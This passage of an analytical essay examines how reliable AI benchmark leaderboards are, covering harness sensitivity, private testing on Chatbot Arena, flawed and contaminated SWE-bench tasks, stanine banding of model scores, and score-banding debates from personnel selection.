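A longer benchmark would reduce the winner's inflation, but slowly. By Xu and colleagues' estimate, halving it takes about four times as many tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring it down to half a point and 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth. Many newer benchmarks are much shorter, because each task takes an agent a long time. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index built from three benchmarks with 66, 124 and 132 tasks, each attempted three times. Repeated attempts average out the luck of a single run but not the luck of which tasks are on the test. If a model always passed 70% of the tasks in the 66-task benchmark and always failed the rest, its score would still have a standard error of 5.6 points.

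### Different harnesses, different winners

A harness is the set of prompts, rules for reading answers and software used to run a benchmark on a model. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all similar to ones that researchers use. Twenty-four setups combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats (for example, labelling the options with letters or with digits). The other two ignored what the model wrote and treated the option whose text it rated most probable as its answer.

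| Model in first place | Setups won | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 16 | median of 181.5 questions |
| qwen3-14b | 8 | median of 98.5 questions |
| llama3.3-70b | 1 | 1 question |
| mixtral-8x7b | 1 | 3 questions |

The last two wins are effectively ties, but the first two models won most of their setups clearly, with median leads of 4.9 and 2.7 points. The standard error of a gap on this many questions is at most about 1.2 points, even if the two models' results are unrelated, so both leads are statistically significant. With otherwise identical prompts, gemma4-31b won whenever the options were labelled with letters, and qwen3-14b won whenever they were labelled with digits. A test with ten times as many questions would only have made each setup's result more certain.

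The method of reading answers affected the results most. Models answered 60% of the questions correctly in every option order, 40% in every prompt format and 31% under every method of reading answers. Under the two setups based on probability, gemma4-31b fell to 9th and 10th place. Mixtral-8x7b, which was 11th under the standard setup, came first under one of them.

Parupudi also makes the stronger claim that neighbouring models are tied on questions where both give stable results, and that unstable questions account for about 96% of the gaps between them. The changes of winner are better evidence that the harness matters, because a stable question can separate two models only if one gets it right in all 26 setups and the other gets it wrong in all 26. That would be rare even for models of quite different ability.

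All 12 models had openly available weights and between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the questions came from older multiple-choice tests. The largest commercial models might be less sensitive to how options are labelled. Newer benchmarks ask models to write code or carry out long tasks, where option order is irrelevant, but their scores also depend on how the test is run. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Changing the computing resources available to the agent changed the score by 6 points, which is more than the gap between many top entries. Terminal-Bench later used the same approach to set the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and other errors.

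The marking rule can matter as much as the prompt. Pall marked the same answers in two ways, by matching them to a reference text and by having another language model judge them. Text matching can reject a right answer because of its form, such as "19,000 crore" where the reference has "Rs. 19,000 crore". The two rankings of the twelve models had a correlation of −0.27. With so few models, that is not statistically different from zero, but a high score under one rule did not guarantee a high score under the other. One model came last under text matching but tied for first when an answer counted if either method accepted it. Pall also gave the models different answer length limits, which may have contributed to the differences.

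A ranking can keep its broad order when the harness changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, ranked 15 models on summaries of legal texts using three versions of the prompt. Models in the middle of the ranking often changed places, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate. The paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

### Private testing on a preference leaderboard

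Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, have no fixed questions. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The website calculates scores from which models beat which, as in chess ratings. A developer that privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best can enter the leaderboard with a score inflated by the winner's curse.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores can vary, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

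LMArena, which runs the site, correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the gap between them, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. On the Arena's scale, that gap corresponds to the higher-scoring copy winning only about 52% of votes against the other. But this explanation doesn't make the ranking more trustworthy, since chance alone put four models between two copies of the same one.

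The two sides disagree more about how much a developer gains from private testing. If 27 equally good versions each had a standard error of 11 points, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. More votes shrink the error, and LMArena estimates the gain at 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes. It adds that new votes after release gradually remove the inflation. Singh and colleagues use simulations to suggest much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on the assumed spread of the simulated scores. LMArena's estimate is more plausible for versions of equal quality. When versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the developer has found the one that users prefer.

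Private versions of a model usually resemble each other, which also limits the inflation. Yang and Chen calculate that testing 27 related versions increases the lead needed to be convincing as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones would. Outsiders cannot make the correction because they don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were. For developers that had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

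*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing 9 of 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The lead was narrow, but this is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Losing nine votes at random would almost never change the top model.

### Faulty, familiar and unrepresentative tasks

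More votes or tasks cannot correct a test that marks good work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the standard error to 0.9 points, but if the new tasks were of the same quality, about one in six would still be flawed.

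OpenAI also found contamination, meaning models had seen parts of the test in training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers do the same.

Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected the software that reads their results, which exposed 169 wrong solutions that had passed. Eleven of the 45 places on the leaderboard changed, and the top two entries, previously at 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%. *SWE-ABS* (2026) made the tests stricter for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points and the second entry moved into first place, but the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.82 with the old one. Scores can therefore be far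 too high even when the models are in roughly the right order.

Contamination may also distort scores more than rankings if it affects all models about equally. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated tasks lowered the top ten scores by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test covering more programming languages. On the second benchmark, entries that used the same model with different agent software lost nearly the same share of their scores. Comparisons between different models are less reliable because one developer's training data may have included more of the test than another's.

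Even a test that is well marked and new to the models can rank them in the wrong order for a buyer whose work differs from what it tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how the same models ranked on tests of common sense and on practical language tasks. Models typically moved by six or seven places, and the top three were seldom the same. Adding more common-sense questions would not have made the rankings agree. Most of the models were small and several years old, so the size of the shift may be different for current ones.

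### Which comparisons are safer

When the gap between two models on a single test is large, their order usually doesn't depend on which tasks were chosen. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research, compared five general-purpose models. When its developers resampled the problems 10,000 times, GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of the samples, and both GPT-6 models beat the other three in 94%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares how well four models propose testable research ideas, and all 10,000 samples gave the same order. Resampling doesn't change the harness or the marking method, so these results are evidence that the models differ on each test's kind of task under the harness and marking method it used.

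*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro kept first place on a test with 899 questions in at least 94% of random samples half the size of the test. However, gaps of less than about 2 points between models were not statistically significant, and the paper warns against ranking closely matched models in the middle of the table. This 2-point threshold is specific to that test and those models, and would be much too small for a benchmark of 66 tasks.

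New questions test a ranking more severely than resampling the old ones does. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded the questions in existing benchmarks, most models' scores fell but the rankings stayed largely the same. The drop suggests that the original wording had inflated those models' scores. The stable rankings are encouraging but limited evidence that an order would hold on new questions, because rewording a question changes less than writing a new one.

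A lead on several relevant benchmarks gives a buyer better reason to choose a model than a lead of a point or two on one, because separate benchmarks differ in their tasks and often in their harnesses. For 44 recently released systems, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) measures how well scores on other benchmarks predict which of two systems will do better on a given one. Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. The predictions were right for 83%, which still leaves roughly one in six wrong.

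## What happens when AI leaderboards are put into nine bands

Stanines hide some misleading differences on AI leaderboards, but they create or enlarge others. On nine of the 14 leaderboards that Xu and colleagues analysed, converting the scores to stanines by percentage splits the top tier between bands. A model's band also depends on which other models are on the list, so it can change when another developer adds or withdraws an entry.

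### A leaderboard with 173 entries

SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries in February 2026. The top 4% is 6.92 entries, which rounds to seven, so 1st to 7th place get a 9. The next 7%, from 8th to 19th place, get an 8, and 20th to 40th place get a 7.

The seven entries in band 9 solved between 384 and 396 of the 500 tasks. The leaderboard shows four different scores for them, from 76.8% to 79.2%, and readers could easily take each gap as a difference in quality. Stanines give all seven the same score, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

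The improvement ends at 7th place. The first 13 entries share a tier, but the first seven get a 9 and the other six get an 8. If the entry in 8th place had solved 383 tasks, one fewer than the three in joint fifth, it would be a whole band below them. Of the 78 pairs that the 13 entries form, exact scores show a gap in up to 73, and stanines still show a gap in 42. Band 8 also includes the entries from 14th to 19th place, which are in lower tiers.

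The rank intervals that Xu and colleagues calculated indicate how easily an entry could change bands on another set of tasks. The intervals for the top three entries fall entirely within band 9. The fourth entry's interval runs from 2nd to 13th place, so it could get a 9 or an 8. The two entries tied for ninth could finish from 5th to 21st, which covers bands 9, 8 and 7.

### Leaderboards with few models

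The results are worse on short lists such as SWE-bench Pro, which has 14 models. By the halfway formula, the leader's percentile rank is 13.5 out of 14, or 96.4%, and the next three models are at 89.3%, 82.1% and 75.0%. These four models get stanines of 9, 8, 7 and 6, although they all share the top tier. The fifth and sixth models also get a 6, so the fourth model shares a band with two models from lower tiers but none from its own.

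The leader came first in 75% of the resampled benchmarks and the third model in only 2%, so there is fair evidence that the leader is better than the third. There is much less evidence that each model is better than the one ranked just below it.

Tau2 Airline has only seven models, and each gets a different stanine, from 8 down to 2. Yet the first five share a tier, and with 90% rank intervals instead of 80%, all seven share one.

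Any seven models without ties would get the same set of stanines. Tau2 Telecom also has seven models, and their stanines again run from 8 to 2, even though its leader came first in 94% of the samples and has a tier to itself. Someone who saw only the stanines could not tell which test clearly separates its leader from the other models and which may not separate any models.

The leader gets an 8 in both cases because a 9 requires a percentile rank above 96, which is impossible with fewer than 13 models. The SWE-bench Multimodal leaderboard has 12 models, so adding one in last place would move its leader from 8 to 9.

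The next table applies the percentage method to all 14 leaderboards, assuming no ties except the known ones on SWE-bench Verified. The last column counts the lower-tier models that share a band with a top-tier model.

| Benchmark | Models | Top tier | Stanines in the top tier | Lower-tier models in the same bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline | 7 | 5 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0 |
| Tau2 Retail | 7 | 5 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0 |
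| Tau2 Telecom | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| SWE Multimodal | 12 | 5 | 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 0 |
| SWE Multilingual | 14 | 9 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 2 |
| SWE Pro | 14 | 4 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 2 |
| SWE Bash-only | 41 | 6 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 63 | 2 | 9, 9 | 1 |
| LiveBench Instructions | 81 | 19 | three 9s, six 8s, ten 7s | 0 |
| LiveBench Language | 81 | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 5 |
| LiveBench Coding | 81 | 2 | 9, 9 | 1 |
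| LiveBench pooled | 81 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| SWE Verified | 173 | 13 | seven 9s, six 8s | 6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 208 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 | 5 |

On the pooled LiveBench results, stanines hide a difference that the data support. The leader came first in 99% of the samples but gets the same 9 as the models in second and third place. On the nine leaderboards where the bands split the top tier, they suggest doubtful differences.

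Setting the bands by distance from the mean would not solve the problem with short lists. If seven models were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about one standard error. Each band is half a standard deviation wide, so it would cover only about half a standard error, and the models would again be scattered across several bands.

### Which models to compare

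When bands are set by distance from the mean, the choice of norm group matters as much on SWE-bench Verified as it did for models A and B. Suppose the norm group includes every model ever tested, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Each inner band is then 10 points wide. Band 8 runs from 75% to 85%, so it holds all seven leading entries, and the bands would not help a buyer choose between them.

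Now suppose the norm group contains only the strongest models, with a mean of 77% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Each band is then 1 point wide, which is less than the 1.8-point standard error of a single score. The top three entries would get a 7 and the next four a 5. The third and fourth entries would be two stanines apart, although they differ by only seven tasks, or 1.4 points. A reader who ignored differences of less than two stanines would still treat that gap as real.

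These means and standard deviations are invented, but real leaderboards show a similar contrast. Xu and colleagues found that the median gap between the highest and lowest scores on the 14 benchmarks was 14.8 times one model's standard error. If models were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be about 4.3 standard errors and a stanine would be 2.1 standard errors wide, which is a reasonable width for a band.

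The top ten models, or all of them on lists with fewer than ten, were much closer together. On six benchmarks they spanned less than 3 standard errors, which is about what chance alone would produce among ten equally good models. If ten models were spread evenly over 3 standard errors, each stanine would be half a standard error wide. This comparison is rough because it treats the models' results as independent. If the models tend to solve the same tasks, the gaps between their scores are more reliable than the comparison suggests.

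No single norm group suits every reader. A researcher studying progress over several years might want to include every model, while a company buying a model this month would compare only those on sale. The best remedy is to print the norm group next to the stanine, along with the width of a band in standard errors. One model can then have several stanines at once, and readers lose the simplicity of a single digit.

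Combining several benchmarks makes the problem worse, as the website *LLM Rankings* shows. It gives each model a percentile among all the models on a benchmark, then takes the median of those percentiles. But the benchmarks don't all include the same models. By the halfway formula, second place would be the 79th percentile on a list of seven models and the 98th on a list of 81. Second place on the shorter list could still be more impressive if those seven were all leading models and the 81 included many old ones.

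*LLM Rankings* also penalises models with little data. On its scale, 0 is the best percentile and 1 the worst, and it adds 0.25 to the result of any model with only one benchmark. A model at 0.05 would move to 0.30, which is like falling from stanine 8 to stanine 6. The penalty discourages readers from trusting a single result, but it makes a model look worse just because it hasn't been tested much.

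### Korean exam grades for AI models

No leaderboard appears to give AI models stanines with other AI models as the norm group. The closest case is the *Korean SAT LLM Leaderboard*, which uses past papers from South Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). Grades in the CSAT's Korean-language section are stanines in reverse order, with a 1 for the top 4%, and the norm group is the human test-takers.

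The leaderboard gives results for the ten papers from 2015 to 2024. The next table compares its top two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with grades in brackets.

| Exam | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 77 (4) | 68 (5) | 9 |
| 2016 | 84 (3) | 87 (3) | 3 |
| 2017 | 86 (2) | 80 (3) | 6 |
| 2018 | 77 (4) | 78 (4) | 1 |
| 2019 | 74 (3) | 68 (4) | 6 |
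| 2020 | 76 (4) | 65 (5) | 11 |
| 2021 | 69 (4) | 70 (4) | 1 |
| 2022 | 70 (4) | 69 (4) | 1 |
| 2023 | 81 (4) | 87 (3) | 6 |
| 2024 | 65 (4) | 77 (3) | 12 |

At first sight, the grades work as Thorndike hoped. The models get the same grade in the four years when they were at most 3 points apart, and different grades in the six years when they were at least 6 points apart.

But a 45-question paper is too short to reliably detect a gap of 6 points, or even 12. A score of 77% has a standard error of about 6 points, and none of the ten gaps is statistically significant, even if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Over the ten papers, GPT-4o averaged 75.9 points and Llama 74.9. The grades hid the smallest gaps, but the models still got different grades in six of the ten years, with GPT-4o ahead in four and Llama in two.

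Other pairs of models fell into different bands despite nearly equal scores. On the 2017 paper, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 71 and got a 4, while Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70 and got a 5.

One advantage of a human norm group is that it accounts for the difficulty of each exam. GPT-4o got a 3 for 74 points on the 2019 exam but only a 4 for 81 points on the 2023 exam. The group is also very large. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), 554,174 people sat the 2026 exam, so chance differences in who took it hardly affect the grade cutoffs. Adding another AI model does not change the cutoffs at all.

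The drawback is that the grades compare a model with Korean school-leavers on an exam paper written for them, which is of limited use to someone choosing between two models. Models may also have seen old papers and their answers in training, which would make comparisons with pupils who had not seen them unreliable. The leaderboard keeps a separate list for the 2025 paper, where only models released before the exam can have an official place, but that rule cannot prevent the problem for the ten older papers.

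### A band that changes while the score stays the same

When the norm group is other models, a model's band can change even though its own results don't. On SWE-bench Verified, an entry alone in 7th place gets a 9. If a better entry is added, the original entry drops to 8th of 174 and gets an 8.

Adding weak entries has the opposite effect. The entry in 8th place would rise from 8 to 9 if 15 new entries joined below it, because it would then be 8th of 188. Retiring old models can lower a stanine. If the leaderboard removed the 73 lowest entries, the three tied for fifth would drop from 9 to 8, and the entry in 13th place would drop from 8 to 7.

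The norms can go out of date quickly. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, so an entry that led at the start of the year had at least 13 entries above it by the end. In a group of 173, that would put it in stanine 8 at best. A buyer who compared its stanines from the start and end of the year might think the model had got worse, when in fact its rivals had improved.

One repair is for the organisers to choose a dated list of models as a fixed reference set, calculate the cuts once and apply them to every later model. With the February 2026 entries as the reference set, a new model that scored 77% would get a 9 regardless of which other models joined. Schools use published norm tables this way, and it would stop most of the unwanted movement.

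A fixed reference set would go out of date quickly because AI models improve much faster than school pupils. Soon every new leading model would get a 9, and the organisers would have to choose a new reference set. They could label each score with its edition, for example "9 on the 2026 norms", but readers would need conversion tables like those that ETS published for the GRE to compare scores between editions.

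Mixing exam editions can mislead even when the scale has not changed. After the CSAT of November 2026, the Korean broadcaster JTBC gave the new Korean-language paper to the free version of ChatGPT, which scored 76. 김 (2026), in *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*, reports that 76 would have been a grade 3 by the previous year's cutoffs, but warns that this was not an actual grade for the new exam. On the 2025 paper, a score of 78 earned only an estimated grade 4.

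Another fix is to divide exact scores into fixed bands, such as 70 to 80% and 80 to 90%. These bands never go out of date because they don't depend on other models. South Korea may move in this direction. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) reports that the National Education Commission has proposed considering "absolute grading" for the CSAT, which means grading by score instead of rank.

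Fixed cuts are probably the better choice for a benchmark that will stay in use for several years. But the resulting bands are no longer stanines, and somebody has to justify where the cuts fall. A cut at 80% means little unless a model that solves 80% of the tasks is noticeably more useful than one that solves 75%. The organisers would also have to keep the harness the same, since a new time limit or prompt could move a model across a cut.

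### Several entries from one model

Entries on SWE-bench Verified can share a language model and differ only in their agent software or settings. Three of the seven entries in band 9 use Claude 4.5 Opus. They are the two leaders, both at 79.2%, and one of the three entries at 76.8%.

A developer can lower a rival's stanine by submitting near-copies of its own model. On a list of 41 models, second place gets a 9. Suppose the developer in first place submits five more versions of its model, and all of them finish just ahead of the second-place model. That model is now 7th of 46 and gets a 7, although still only one other developer is ahead of it. A developer could also raise its best model's stanine by submitting several weak variants to fill the bottom of the list.

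The organisers could count each underlying model once when they set the cuts, and still give every variant a stanine. This would remove most of the problem with little extra work, but deciding what counts as a variant takes judgement. The entries with Claude 4.5 Opus differ by up to 12 tasks depending on the agent software and the effort setting. These are different products to a buyer of agent software, but three measurements of the same model to someone buying access to a language model. Some companies also do not disclose which model their agent uses.

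### Scores close to 100%

When many models get nearly everything right, the top stanines can be empty. Suppose 12 models out of 50 answer every question correctly. They share a percentile rank of 88, because 38 models are below them and half of their own group counts as below. All 12 therefore get a 7, and no model gets an 8 or 9. Bands can also be set by distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a perfect score still gets a 7, since a 9 would require 107.5%.

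The test has no questions difficult enough to show whether one of the 12 models is much better than the others. Readers would probably misread a 7 as a sign that better models exist.

Grades based on a human norm group put perfect scorers in the top grade, but they soon stop separating AI models. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview missed one of the 45 questions in the CSAT's Korean-language paper and scored 97 points, which the Asia Business Daily reported as a top grade in *ChatGPT Solves Korean CSAT in 35 Minutes and Achieves 'Top Grade'*. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 56 Korean-language questions that JTBC gave it. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that the same model also correctly answered all 74 questions on English reading and mathematics. Both models' Korean results fall in the top grade, so the grade would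 not show any further progress.

Jung also tried the free versions of two other products. Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right and ChatGPT got 60, but ChatGPT had marked 12 of the 14 questions it didn't get right as unconfirmed. The products' settings and tools also differed, and according to the article, the comparison was not a controlled ranking. Converting the results to grades would have hidden the reasons for the gap, which were more informative than its size.

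More bands would not help, because the models at the top have identical scores. The test needs harder questions, but adding them makes it difficult to compare models that took the new version with those that took only the old one.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applies item response theory to a leaderboard. This method estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model, and a right answer to a hard question counts for more than a right answer to an easy one. If two versions of a test share enough questions, the organisers can put all the models on one scale and set lasting cutoffs for the bands. But the estimates need results from many models, so the method would not work for a new benchmark with only seven models.

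Federiakin thinks reliability is generally not a concern for AI benchmarks, because a long enough test has almost no measurement error. That is reasonable for MMLU, which has 15,908 questions and gives a score of 80% a standard error of 0.3 points, but not for Tau2 Airline, which has 50 tasks. A better scale would make versions comparable, but it would not make a short test precise.

### Aiming just above a cut

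Developers already have a reason to raise their scores, but with bands they would gain most from raising scores that are just below a cut. Suppose the cut for band 9 is 77%, and a model averages 76.5% on the same tasks with a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run. A single run has a 31% chance of reaching band 9. If the developer can submit the best of five runs, the chance rises to 84%.

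The same trick would raise an exact score by about 1.2 points on average. That might move a model up a place or two in a ranking, but moving up a band could look like a real advance, as an extra half-star did for restaurants on Yelp.

When a model is far from a cut, bands weaken the incentive to repeat an evaluation in the hope of a higher score. If a band is 10 points wide, a developer whose model is in the middle gains nothing from an extra point, so repeated attempts waste money. But the developer also gets no credit for a real improvement of 4 points. When a band is only 1 point wide, as in the group of strong models, nearly every model is close enough to a cut for a lucky run to raise its band.

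That AI developers would respond like this is a prediction, but they do care about visible thresholds. One stated aim of the *Korean SAT LLM Leaderboard* is to help openly available models reach grade 1, and it invites developers to submit their own fine-tuned models.

The simplest defence is for the organisers to run the test themselves and fix the number of runs in advance. If they averaged five runs, the model in the example would have only a 13% chance of reaching band 9. Five runs cost five times as much as one, which is a serious expense for agents that work on each task for hours. This defence also fails if developers can practise on the same tasks beforehand, so the organisers would need to keep some tasks secret. Outsiders could not then check those tasks for errors.

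Printing the exact score beside the band would cost almost nothing and would expose a model that had only just crossed a cut.

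## Bands whose width follows the measurement error

A stanine's width depends on how much the models' scores vary, so a stanine can be much wider or narrower than the error in those scores. Psychologists who design hiring tests have an alternative band whose width is based on the error. These bands also serve Thorndike's aim of discouraging decisions based on small differences, and they get narrower as a test gets more precise. But they still have edges, which psychologists have argued about since 1991.

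### Score bands in hiring

An employer that hires strictly by test score prefers an applicant with 91 points to one with 90. In 1991 Wayne Cascio and three colleagues proposed treating applicants as equal if their scores are too close to tell apart. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the formula. The band starts at the highest score and extends downwards by

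1.96 × √2 × s × √(1 − r)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability of the test. As before, s√(1 − r) is the standard error of one score. Multiplying it by √2 gives the standard error of the difference between two scores, and 1.96 is the usual threshold for 95% confidence. If the standard deviation is 10 points and the reliability is 0.90, the band is 8.8 points wide. With a top score of 95, everyone who scored 87 or more is in it.

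That band is almost two stanines wide. With a reliability of 0.97 it would be one stanine wide, and with 0.99 about half a stanine. Below 0.87 it is wider than one standard deviation. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that when reliability is moderate or low, a band is likely to include a large share of the applicants.

Cascio and his colleagues argued that if a test cannot show which of two applicants is more able, there is little reason to expect one to do the job better. The employer can then choose between them on other grounds. This appealed to American employers because tests of cognitive ability predicted job performance but led them to reject many applicants from minority groups. Someone choosing between AI models could likewise pick the cheapest or fastest model in a band.

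Bands can be fixed or sliding. A fixed band stays in place until the employer has hired everyone in it. A sliding band moves down whenever the employer hires the top scorer, because the next-highest score becomes the top of the band. San Francisco planned to use a sliding band for some police promotions after its 1989 examinations, and asked a federal court to confirm that this was legal. The officers' union opposed the plan and appealed when the court approved it. The Ninth Circuit's *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992) records a 4.0-point band for sergeants, which included 52 of 747 candidates, and a 5.48-point band for assistant inspectors, which included 71 of 831.

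The appeal court upheld the plan. The lower court had at first rejected a version in which race alone decided between candidates in the same band, so the city added professional conduct, education, and training and experience as criteria. The appeal judges noted that with a sliding band, nobody loses a promotion to a candidate whose score is significantly lower. By their account, the city multiplied 1.96 by the standard error of a single score and left out the √2. Including it would have widened the bands to 5.7 and 7.7 points.

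In hiring, the choice between fixed and sliding bands may matter less than who applies for the job. *Modeling the Effects of Banding in Personnel Selection* (1995) simulated hiring while varying eight factors, including the type of band. The makeup of the applicant pool affected the results considerably more than the design of the selection system did.

### The dispute over the edges

The psychologist Frank Schmidt replied to Cascio and his colleagues in 1991 that "all banding procedures in personnel selection are fatally flawed logically". In the example above, the employer would ignore the 8 points between 95 and 87 but act on the single point between 87 and 86.

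Schmidt's side also argued that banding, applied consistently, would put everyone in one band. If 95 is treated as equal to 87 because the difference is not significant, then 87 must also be treated as equal to 79, 79 as equal to 71, and so on down the list. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a university course outline that summarises the debate, says the test would then no longer distinguish between candidates, and the employer would have to choose at random or on subjective grounds.

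*Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) accepts that bands are inconsistent in this way but denies that the flaw is fatal, since many accepted ways of measuring and making decisions share it. School grades are an example. This is a fair defence of banding by an employer, who has to draw a line somewhere because jobs are limited, but a weaker defence of bands on a leaderboard, which could just show the scores.

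A better answer to the chain argument is that failing to find a difference between two people does not show that they are equal. The gap between 95 and 87 could be due to chance, and so could the gap between 87 and 79, but a gap of 16 points very probably isn't. A sliding band is consistent with this because it compares each applicant only with the best one still available. The drawback is that it produces a shortlist, not labels for the whole list, but a shortlist may be all a buyer of AI models needs. If the leading model is too expensive, the buyer can cross it off and start the band again from the next one.

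The union in San Francisco complained instead that even when two scores are close, the higher scorer is more likely than not to be the better candidate. This is true, so an employer that picks at random within a band gives up some quality. The lower court had heard evidence that the other criteria could make up for the loss, because the test was an imprecise guide to job performance.

Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001), in *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*, put ten questions about banding to proponents, critics and neutral observers. According to the course outline, Kevin Murphy, a neutral observer, thought banding was second best, and that employers who want a diverse workforce should probably make diversity one of the selection criteria. The same reasoning suggests weighing an AI model's price directly against its score, since banding lets price decide only between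 models in the same band. Robert Guion, also neutral, added that even a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter to an organisation.

### Which errors to count

A band will have the wrong width if the measurement error is estimated badly. In *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018) studied interviews for 37 jobs in a city government, where two raters scored each candidate. The traditional method measures how closely the two raters' average scores agree. Their alternative also includes error from the choice of interview questions, since many candidates did well on some questions and badly on others. For one job, switching to the alternative lowered the reliability estimate from 0.91 to 0.34 and made the band 2.7 times as wide for the same interviews and ratings.

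AI evaluations have the same problem. A standard error based on the number of tasks leaves out variation due to the harness, which changed the winner in Parupudi's experiment with 12 models. A band calculated from that standard error would be too narrow for a buyer whose setup differs from the benchmark's.

Counting every source of error can also make bands too wide to be useful. With a reliability of 0.45, a band of two standard errors of the difference covers 2.1 standard deviations. If the best applicant is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, about a third of a normally distributed group falls in the band. Scherbaum and colleagues give a similar example in which the band includes nearly everyone, but they mix raw points with standard deviations. For ratings, they recommend a width of one standard error, which would include only the top 7% here.

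Aguinis and colleagues object that the usual band is based only on the test, while employers want to know about job performance. Their method starts with a measure of job performance, calculates how far apart two ratings must be to count as different, and then finds the test scores that predict a gap of that size. In their example, interviewers score applicants up to 5, and supervisors' ratings have a standard deviation of 53 points. Ratings less than 37 points apart count as equal, so interview scores from 4.19 to 5 fall in the same band. A band of one standard error based only on the interview's reliability would have covered only scores from about 4.7 to 5.

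Linking a score to an outcome is a good idea, and few AI benchmarks do it. But this method oddly widens the band when supervisors rate performance less consistently, even though that inconsistency isn't evidence about the applicants. For AI, it would be more useful to find out how large a difference in practical performance matters to the buyer, and then work out which difference in benchmark scores predicts it.

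### How sure to be before stating an order

The usual 95% threshold involves an unstated judgement about how bad mistakes are. The points system of Kline and colleagues makes that judgement explicit. A correct order earns λ points, a wrong one loses 1 and a tie earns nothing, so stating an order raises the expected score only when its probability of being correct is above 1/(1 + λ).

Running the system backwards gives the λ implied by other rules. If two candidates were equally likely to be better before their scores were known, a gap at the edge of a 95% band means that the higher scorer is 97.5% likely to be better. Requiring that much certainty makes sense only if a wrong order is 39 times as bad as a right one is good. A band of one standard error requires 84% certainty, which implies a ratio of about 5. Kline and colleagues' choice of λ = 0.25 requires 80%, which implies a ratio of 4.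 The San Francisco union, which wanted promotions strictly by score, was in effect arguing for a ratio of 1.

Kline and colleagues also derive λ from how much the audience already knows. Suppose everyone chooses the employer with the better grade when two employers' grades differ. When the grades are the same, informed readers still choose the better employer, while the rest guess. If the informed share is q, the best λ is (1 − q)/(1 + q), so 0.25 suits an audience in which 60% are informed. For an audience that knows nothing, λ is 1 and every pair should be ranked, because even weak evidence is better than guessing. This conclusion no longer holds if readers would pay more for the higher-ranked option.

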